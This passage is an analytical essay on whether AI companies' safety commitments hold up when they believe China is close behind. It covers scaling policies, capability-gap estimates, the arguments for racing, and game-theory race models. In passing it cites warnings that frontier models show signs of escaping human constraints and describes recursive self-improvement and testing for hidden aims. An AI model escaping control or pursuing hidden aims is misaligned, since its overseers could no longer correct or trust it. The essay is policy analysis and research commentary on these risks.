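# Do AI researchers' safety commitments survive when they believe a rival state is close?

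## What counts as a safety commitment, and as breaking one

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have published promises to stop, delay or limit their own work if it becomes too dangerous. Individual researchers have made similar promises, as scientists in other fields did before them. These promises become much harder to keep once the danger is near and another country seems about to build the same thing.

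A company might promise to pause training stronger models whenever its safeguards fall behind. If its next model were almost ready but the safeguards were not, would the promise survive news that a Chinese model of similar strength was months away? Pausing might give the lead to a developer with weaker safeguards, in a state the company's executives distrust, but continuing would make the promise meaningless in the circumstances it was made for.

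Both halves of the case have real counterparts. Until February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Raschka (2026) compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was at the level a public American model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when the Chinese model's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew only because 29 more days had passed. The comparison leaves out whatever the companies keep private.

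A *safety commitment* is a stated promise to stop, delay, limit or refuse some work on AI under specified conditions, to prevent harm. A researcher who quietly avoids weapons projects hasn't made a safety commitment, because nobody can hold them to a preference they never stated. A *race belief* is the belief that a rival state is close to matching or overtaking one's own side in a decisive technology, as many physicists believed of Germany in the early 1940s.

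The belief that a rival state is close puts a safety commitment under strain, whether or not the belief is correct. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put China six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented as a rival to American ones. The two reports are compatible, since one concerns hacking and the other a model as a whole. But someone who had read only the first would have thought China was further behind than someone who had read only the second.

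### Kinds of commitment

Safety commitments differ most in who can undo them. The simplest kind is a scientist's personal decision to decline a project or resign from it, which the scientist can reverse at any time without asking anyone. The decision binds nobody else, so the employer can usually fill the post.

In a joint pledge, several people or companies make the same promise in public, often with a government as host. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). The White House obtained an earlier pledge from AI companies in 2023, which they said they would follow until regulation covering the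 same issues came into force.

A company policy is a promise that one company writes for itself. The policies that matter most here come from *frontier companies*, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build *frontier models*, AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Such a company's *safety framework* is its published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one example. Under its rules, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a revision. The board approves it after consulting a trust that has a role in the company's governance, and customers, governments and rivals have no vote. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

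A contract term binds both parties, and neither can change it alone. In AI, the usual example is a *use restriction*, a rule against using a company's models for a named purpose such as autonomous weapons. A company can put the same rule in its own policy, where it is easier to drop. In a contract, the rule comes under pressure mainly at signing and renewal, when the customer can take its money elsewhere.

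A law comes from a legislature and carries penalties, and a company can lobby against it but cannot repeal it. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and notes in a footnote that separate documents cover compliance with laws such as SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The company could therefore rewrite the policy without changing its legal duties.

The last kind of commitment is the treaty, the only one here that can place a legal duty on the rival state itself. A treaty depends on *verification*, any means by which one party can check that another is keeping a promise. Verification is hard between rival states and easier within a single company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company admit *embedded evaluators*, outside inspectors with ongoing, employee-like access who check whether the company keeps its commitments. Amodei cites as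 precedent the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own employees.

Each of the six kinds of commitment can be *unilateral*, binding its maker whatever rivals do, or *conditional*, binding only while a stated condition holds, such as rivals doing the same. Amodei's essay argues for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping all development. Its main worry is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. The essay contains both types of commitment. Anthropic took on the embedded evaluators immediately, without requiring rivals to do the same. Limits on the speed of progress were conditional on agreement among companies in democratic countries, and a worldwide arrangement was conditional on agreement with governments such as China's.

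A *competitor clause* is a passage in a safety framework that lets a company relax its safeguards in response to what competitors do.

### What can happen to a promise

"Kept" and "broken" are too few categories for what actually happens. The examples in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept at a cost | The condition arose, the maker did as promised, and it hurt | A company holds back a finished model for four months and loses its largest customer to a rival |
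| Rewritten before it bound | The maker changed the promise before the condition arose | A month before a model reaches the danger threshold, the board changes "we will pause" to "we will consider pausing" |
| Released by its own terms | The promise contained an exit, and events opened it | A company promises to delay only while no rival is within a year of it; a rival catches up and training resumes |
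| Broken | The condition arose, the promise still stood, and the maker did otherwise | A policy forbids training without a security review; the company trains the model and skips the review |
| Never tested | The condition has not arisen | A researcher vows never to work on autonomous weapons, and nobody ever asks |

People argue most over the line between a rewritten promise and a broken one, as they did when Anthropic withdrew its pause promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a staff member in a personal capacity, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Both can be right, because a text may allow revision while the people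 who speak for it give a firmer impression, and their listeners then feel that a promise to them has been broken. The categories in the table depend on the text and on whether its condition had arisen. They don't cover the loss of trust, which is real and can be as great when a promise is rewritten as when it is broken.

A belief about the race can also end a commitment without anyone breaking or rewriting it. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy covers the case in which the company has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The duty to delay therefore depends on the company's own belief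 about its lead. Because that duty begins only with clear evidence of a lead, doubt about how close competitors are is enough to keep it from starting. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which is a statement of intent and not a promise.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues assessed whether the 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledge had kept it. The pledge's eight commitments gave no criteria for success, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge, and scored every company on all 30. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI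 highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero there may have guarded its weights well and kept quiet for security reasons, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their scores measure what companies disclosed, which was all outsiders could assess, since the pledge came with no monitoring or penalties. The researchers also recommend that signatories report whether they did anything they would not have done without the pledge. This matters here because a company that promises what it already planned to do, and then does it, has shown nothing about how its promises fare under pressure. For this reason, the first outcome in the table is "kept at a cost" rather than "kept".

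### Telling race belief from other causes

If the company in the opening case drops its promise, fear of China is one possible explanation. The company may instead fear an American competitor, a loss of revenue, or its own government, which can be both regulator and customer. It may also have changed its mind about the risk, as Anthropic did in October 2024. The first version of Anthropic's policy automatically required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive on its own. The second version treated that level as a reason for more testing, because the company had concluded that it did not call for the stricter standard. Anthropic weakened its promise for a technical reason that did not involve a rival.

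Commercial pressure can lead companies to abandon restraint even without a foreign rival. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes American frontier companies as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all held back. None wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not exploit it. Martin also points to pressure from the stock market. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week their leaders called for a slowdown. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one company weakens its safety standards, the market gives the others a reason to follow.

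Several of these causes will usually be present at once, and no single piece of evidence separates them. Five tests narrow the matter down.

A reason people gave at the time is better evidence than one they gave years later, when they knew how things had turned out. Amodei (2026) states race belief plainly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An Anthropic executive gave a different reason for dropping the pause promise, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats the remark, which mentions no state. People may also cite national security or safety because it sounds better than quarterly revenue. When American executives called for a slowdown, Global Times'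 *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) attributed the call to a wish to keep their hold on the market. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in saying so, but the suspicion is not absurd, so a speaker's stated reason is not enough to establish the motive.

The timing of a reversal is harder to misrepresent than the reasons given for it. If the belief that a rival state was close caused the reversal, it should follow news about that state, or at least a change in what people thought about it. A reversal just after a lost contract or a competitor's product launch suggests another cause. But in AI, all these things now happen every few weeks, so almost any decision comes shortly after some alarming news from China.

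The identity of the rival also matters. "Competitors" in an American company's documents may mean other American companies. Even when the company names a Chinese rival such as Moonshot, it may be worried about the balance of power between states or about losing customers. Axios reported that American businesses were moving routine work to cheaper open-weight models, which one technology executive said could cost up to 50 times less.

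Another test of why a promise was broken is what keeping it would have meant losing. If a pause would have meant losing months of a narrow lead but hardly any money, the belief that a rival is close becomes a more plausible cause. If it would have meant losing a large contract and made no difference to the rival state's progress, money is the better guess. In practice a long pause means losing both, so the test works best on smaller promises, such as a ban on one military use, where the two losses are easier to tell apart.

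The most telling comparison is with people who did not share the race belief. If sceptics in the same company or laboratory, with the same salaries and customers, kept a promise that believers gave up, the belief probably contributed. If both groups gave it up, something else was pushing them. Such clean comparisons are rare, but it is also useful to compare people who share the belief and draw different conclusions from it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that the American lead over China is short, far shorter than the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires. Lifland therefore argues that AI research should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal, and should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. This shows that a person can believe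 the rival is close and still want to stop, although the comparison with Amodei is imperfect because Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a research group with no frontier model to sell.

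## The argument that a close rival justifies moving a line

Amodei and Lifland both think the American lead is short, and they draw different conclusions from it. A short lead therefore cannot be enough, by itself, to justify moving a line, which here means relaxing a safety commitment or the threshold at which it binds. The full argument needs five premises:

1. The rival is close.
2. The rival is racing for the same thing.
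3. The rival's victory would be worse than the risk one takes to prevent it.
4. Moving the line changes who wins.
5. The two sides cannot get each other to hold back.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If the rival is years behind, there is time to keep the promise. If it wants something else, it won't win the race one fears losing. Losing may be bad but still better than the accident that hurrying might cause. Relaxing a safeguard that takes a week makes little difference to a lead of several months, and if the rival would also stop, both sides can avoid the danger. An executive who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure that all five are true.

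Advocates of racing to AGI seldom defend all their assumptions in public. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind such statements. The first is that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work) is feasible soon. The second is that whoever controls it first gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough to dominate everyone else. The third is that a country's security depends on who controls it first, and the fourth is that someone else is racing. Together these assumptions give a state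 a reason to hurry, but by themselves they don't give a company a reason to break a promise, because they don't include how much the promise slows it down.

### How close China is

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which only their developers hold. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison gives a rough distance between the two countries' public models. Researchers usually take an open-weight model's score and count back to the date a closed model first reached it. Raschka did this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI, a research group, has its own index of general capability, while Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) used the length of the tasks that models can complete. Two measurements cover hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight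 Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
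| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because of when they were made, since the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI's four months is an average over these changes, and Barry's result came out before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag also depends on the skill measured, since closed models seem to keep a longer lead in hacking than in general ability.

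The gap is probably shrinking. AISI measured a gap in hacking of six to ten months through most of 2025, and of four to seven months more recently. Raschka puts the lag at release at 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Three releases is a small sample, though, and Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, was only 71 days behind in 2024.

All these figures give the age of the closed score that an open-weight model has matched. They don't show how long an open-weight model will need to match today's best. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and nobody knows how long it will take to close that 31-point gap.

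Public scores don't cover unreleased models either. According to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. If so, the true gap is wider than the table shows, unless Chinese companies hold back just as much. The difference in computing power also suggests a wider gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of AI computing power delivered since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%.

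Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier with a seventh of the computing power. American officials attribute this to *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation's role matters because a company that learns by copying stronger models cannot easily overtake them.

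On the public evidence, China is close, but the implications depend on which capability is being compared. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that one country can lead in model scores while another leads in robotics or manufacturing, and that the danger is a specific capability a country cannot counter. A lag in months also doesn't show whether the trailing model is dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind in Barry's comparison, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

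Official estimates of a rival's strength have been badly wrong before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap". An American National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in service in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, a new estimate based on satellite photographs put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and even that was too high. By then John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap, won the presidency and asked Congress to speed up missile production. The false belief had influenced decisions, as had the physicists' mistaken fear of a German bomb. The analysts of 1958 couldn't see how many missiles the Soviet Union had built, so they relied on estimates of its industrial capacity. Analysts of Chinese AI can download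 and test the open-weight models, but they have to judge unreleased models from the developers' chips and staff.

### What China is racing for

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes the idea that China is racing America to *superintelligence*, AI far beyond human ability. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* calls this narrative "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that conclusion and largely agrees with it. It adds that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, some of which may believe what they say while others inflate the threat.

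The case rests largely on AI having seen much less secrecy and much looser controls on technology than the nuclear arms race did. Chinese companies give away the weights of their best models. The US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts models a year or two behind America's while it spends a decade catching up in chips, and tries to get AI into factories, robots and drones sooner than America does. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would be unlikely to choose this strategy.

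There is evidence on the other side, but much of it concerns AI in general. In 2017 China's State Council adopted a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Alibaba's chief executive has gone further, calling AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025). Alexander names Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, as a notable exception to Chinese scepticism about superintelligence.

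The Chinese Communist Party's view may be changing. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an *intelligence explosion*, or runaway recursive self-improvement, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

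The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders regard superintelligence as an American fantasy. Leaders who take it seriously might try to build it first, or they might want an agreement that nobody builds it. The essay's alarmed tone fits wanting an agreement better, and so does an announcement that month by China's economic planning agency, which promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life (ifeng, 2026, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*). But public statements are weak evidence of secret plans, and the older evidence that China is not racing predates this change of tone.

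The argument for moving a line does not require China to be racing for superintelligence. A rival that only follows the leader will still reach a dangerous capability a few months after the leader does. But if the leader slows down, it will also delay that rival.

### Whether losing would be worse than the risk

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shares Amodei's view that democracies must build powerful AI before authoritarian states do. Amadori and colleagues call the strongest version of this view the dominance doctrine. It holds that whoever first has AI that can do AI research will improve fastest, so even a small lead will grow until the leader has weapons and defences that could disarm a rival with little loss to itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. Chinese projects would run the risks of uncontrolled AI that American companies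 try to prevent, and if they avoided those dangers, they could dominate democracies militarily.

Simple arithmetic shows what the comparison requires. Suppose that relaxing a safeguard lowers the chance of a Chinese victory from 30% to 25% and raises the chance that one's own AI causes a catastrophe from 10% to 12%. These numbers are invented. The company gives up two percentage points of safety from catastrophe for five points of safety from China, so the trade pays only if a Chinese victory is at least 40% as bad as the catastrophe. In general, relaxing is worthwhile only if

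(fall in the chance of losing) × (harm of losing) > (rise in the chance of catastrophe) × (harm of catastrophe).

Anyone who thinks China would build AI less carefully should count the added risk of accidents as part of the harm of losing the race. This is the best answer to the criticism that advocates of racing overlook accidents.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain so much. A decisive advantage may require being many steps ahead, and a rival that falls behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. They report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five stops a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic investor presentation, which predicted that the builders of the best 2025/26 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch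 up in subsequent cycles". At the end of 2026 Chinese companies are still months behind, but the gap is not growing, which is early evidence against the prediction.

The harm from moving the line may also be larger than it looks, because a promise to stop makes other safety work useful. Much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, and as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, finding a danger is of little use to a company that won't stop. Speed also does damage, because if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

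Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by worrying that advanced AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would be an obedient weapon. This isn't quite fair, since Amodei's passage on China covers both possibilities. But the more likely it is that nobody can control such systems, the less likely China is to gain anything by winning. Even an American victory that left humans in charge could go badly. Rendall and colleagues argue that a monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

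### What moving the line buys

Alexander's post gives an estimate of how much safety rules would slow American AI companies. The starting point is an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power, worth one to two years. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, run on perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allows $25 million for similar work at a large company. A next-generation model might cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told Alexander that delay and complexity would bring the total to about 1%, and the next round of rules might add another 1%. The advantage would then fall from ten to one to about 9.8 to one. If every tenfold increase in computing power is worth the same one to two years, the rules would shorten the American lead by three to six days.

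Chip policy affects America's lead over China far more than a week of safety testing would. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to about ten times, and legal sales of advanced chips would cut it to about twice. A government willing to sell those chips cannot consistently claim that a week of safety testing would lose the race.

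Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation speeds up innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with producing the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. This claims too much, because a review that Abiri cites found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. That finding supports the view that safety rules do little competitive harm, but not that they spur enough innovation to offset it.

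The claim that moving the line changes who wins is most plausible for a promise to pause, because the company loses time for as long as the pause lasts. A six-month pause in training would be about twice the gap that Raschka measured.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, answers this by arguing that America should race now and then "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra safety work at the dangerous moment. Amodei's proposal that democracies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects applies the same idea. Both limit the time available for caution to the length of the lead, which is about three months by Raschka's figure. But the dangerous moment, when AI begins to improve itself, is also when each month of lead is most valuable under the dominance doctrine. A company that accepts the doctrine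 will therefore have its strongest reason to keep its lead just when it had planned to use some of it for safety work.

### "If we stop, they will build it"

The best-known short version of the argument is that stopping achieves nothing because someone else will build the same thing. A researcher can say this about their replacement, a company about its competitors, and a state about its rival. It is often true for a single researcher, since the employer can hire someone else. It is much less certain for the leader of the field, because it depends on someone else building the same thing at about the same time.

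A country that is behind in AI may depend on the leader to make progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it, partly because a follower can distil the leader's models. Some American officials call distillation the main reason for China's progress. If they are right, an American pause would probably slow China too. The effect would fade once Chinese companies had matched the last American release, but they would then have to advance the frontier themselves with far less computing power. A pause by only one American company would slow China little, because China could keep learning from the others.

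The replacement argument also assumes that the rival will build the thing whatever one does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give illustrative payoffs for two sides that each choose whether to race. The table shows one side's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | As advocates of racing see it | With the risks of a race counted | With doubts about a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
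| This side races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The column for the advocates' view is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing scores higher whether the rival holds back (4 to 3) or races (2 to 0). With both corrections made, racing and holding back score the same against a rival that holds back, but racing still scores higher against a rival that races (1 to 0). The corrections alone therefore don't defeat the argument. That would take a risk of extinction large enough to make a race between both sides worse than letting the rival win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that the risk may be that high, but they leave it out of the numbers.

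Their case therefore depends on whether one side can influence the other. They take no position on how to treat a rival that would race no matter what, because they think no such rival exists. A country that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, while holding back makes a race less likely. They point out that geopolitical rivals cooperated during the Cold War. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about a ban on superintelligence. States might refuse the monitoring that a ban would need, and better algorithms might eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

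Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed another option, deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes near superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, at some risk of war.

None of this shows that China would agree to hold back or keep its word. But the argument for moving a line depends on the much stronger claim that restraint is impossible, and a government that has not seriously sought restraint has little evidence either way. According to Alexander, China is having its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing to America. Each side could be citing the other's determination as a reason not to seek restraint.

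### When the argument could justify breaking a promise

Even if all five premises held, they would show only that racing was the best course for a company that had promised nothing. China was already a major power in AI when Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023. A company that made a unilateral commitment then accepted that a rival might catch up while it waited. The race would justify breaking that commitment only if something happened that the company could not reasonably have expected, such as a sudden Chinese breakthrough. If it always meant to stop only while it was ahead, it should have made the commitment conditional. Breaking a promise also gives the rival a reason to doubt the next one, which makes mutual restraint harder to achieve.

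The argument's weakest premise depends on the kind of promise. For testing and disclosure, it is the claim that moving the line changes who wins, since a few days will rarely decide a race. A long pause could lose a company the lead, so the weakest premise there is that restraint is impossible, which advocates of the argument mostly assume. The argument is weakest for promises to guard model weights, because a company that neglects security to move faster makes its model easier to steal, and the rival it is trying to beat is the most likely thief.

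## Models and experiments on safety in a race

A safety promise is more tempting to break when doing so would win the race. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how much safety each side gives up when all of them face that temptation. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, and later researchers have adapted the idea to races between states.

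### Two teams and a gap

Each team starts with a random capability, then chooses how much safety to practise. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then either works or causes a disaster that hurts everyone. The chance that it works equals the winner's level of safety, regardless of how much safety the other teams chose.

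| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| *c* | A team's capability | 0 to *µ* |
| *µ* | The highest capability a team can have | Above 0 |
| *s* | The safety a team chooses | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds another's success | 0 to 1 |
| *Δ* | The gap in capability between the top two teams | 0 to *µ* |

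A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards other teams. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to *µ*, so skill matters more when *µ* is higher. Dropping all precautions adds 1 point to a team's score, which is a lot when *µ* is 1 and little when *µ* is 10.

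In one example, two teams know each other's capability and have an enmity of 0.5. The leader's capability is 1.5 and the laggard's is 1.1, a wide gap of 0.4. If the leader chose complete safety, its score would be 0.5. The laggard could beat that with a safety level just under 0.6, which would give it nearly a 60% chance of success. It prefers this to the 0.5 it would get from the leader's success, so it would cut its safety and win. To prevent this, the leader lowers its own safety to 0.8, which raises its score to 0.7. The laggard would now need a safety level below 0.4 to win, which would be worth at most 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 (an 80% chance of 0.5), so the laggard has nothing to gain by competing. The leader wins, with a 20% chance of disaster.

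If the laggard's capability rises to 1.4, the gap narrows to 0.1, and the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 before the laggard gives up. At that point the laggard could win only with a safety level below 0.1, and conceding is also worth 0.1 to it. The leader still wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster.

In general, the laggard needs a safety level just below *s* − *Δ* to win, where *s* is the leader's safety, so winning is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the laggard. Conceding is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, and the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

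Under this rule, a leader that mistakes the wide gap for the narrow one will choose a safety level of 0.2 when it could have chosen 0.8 and still won. The mistake raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include promises in their model, but one is easy to add. Suppose the leader in the narrow race makes a binding promise of complete safety, and the laggard knows this. The laggard then wins with a safety level just under 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 10%. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.45. In the wide race, the same promise lets the laggard win with a safety level just under 0.6. The chance of disaster doubles to about 40%, and the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

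With these numbers, a unilateral promise does good in the close race, but it is also hard to keep there. Once the laggard has settled just under 0.9, the leader could retake the lead by lowering its safety from 1 to 0.95, which would raise its payoff from 0.45 to 0.95. The laggard would then cut its own safety, and the cuts would continue until safety reached 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues describe this slide as a ratchet. If both teams could bind themselves to complete safety, the leader would get 1, the laggard would get 0.5, and there would be no risk of disaster.

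Advocates of racing think China is less careful, so they could object to the model's assumption that both teams fear disaster equally. They could also object to the level of enmity it assumes. A leader with an enmity of 1 would get nothing from a rival's success, so it would never gain by losing, although its promise would still make a disaster less likely in the narrow race.

### When knowing more raises the danger

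In the example each team knew both capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own, and when no team knows even that. The last case sounds odd, but in 2013 they thought it close to the truth, because AI researchers knew their resources and had little idea how hard the problem was. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

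| Enmity and range of capability | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's capability cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. It weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, and in these examples it does not cut safety. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak. If both teams follow the same rule, the stronger one wins, so the winner is dangerous only when both are weak. When each team knows both capabilities, the danger comes from a small gap between them. Two strong teams can be as close as two weak ones, so full knowledge is the most dangerous case in the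 first two rows.

The bottom row is an exception, because full knowledge helps there. With capabilities running only from 0 to 1, weak teams are common, and a leader who can see a wide gap doesn't need to hurry. Full knowledge can therefore be better or worse than partial knowledge, depending on the race, but complete ignorance is never worse than either. AI developers know far more about each other's capabilities than they did in 2013, because anyone can compare the benchmark scores of released models.

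The number of teams also affects the chance of disaster. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, the chances in the three cases become 60%, 67% and 67%. The model treats foreign and domestic teams alike. Four American companies racing each other would create much of this danger even without a Chinese team, if they minded losing to each other as much as they minded losing to China.

### Luck, and how much a small lead is worth

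In the model so far, the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the chance of winning rise gradually with a state's lead in score:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

Here *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the formula approaches the rule that the higher score always wins.

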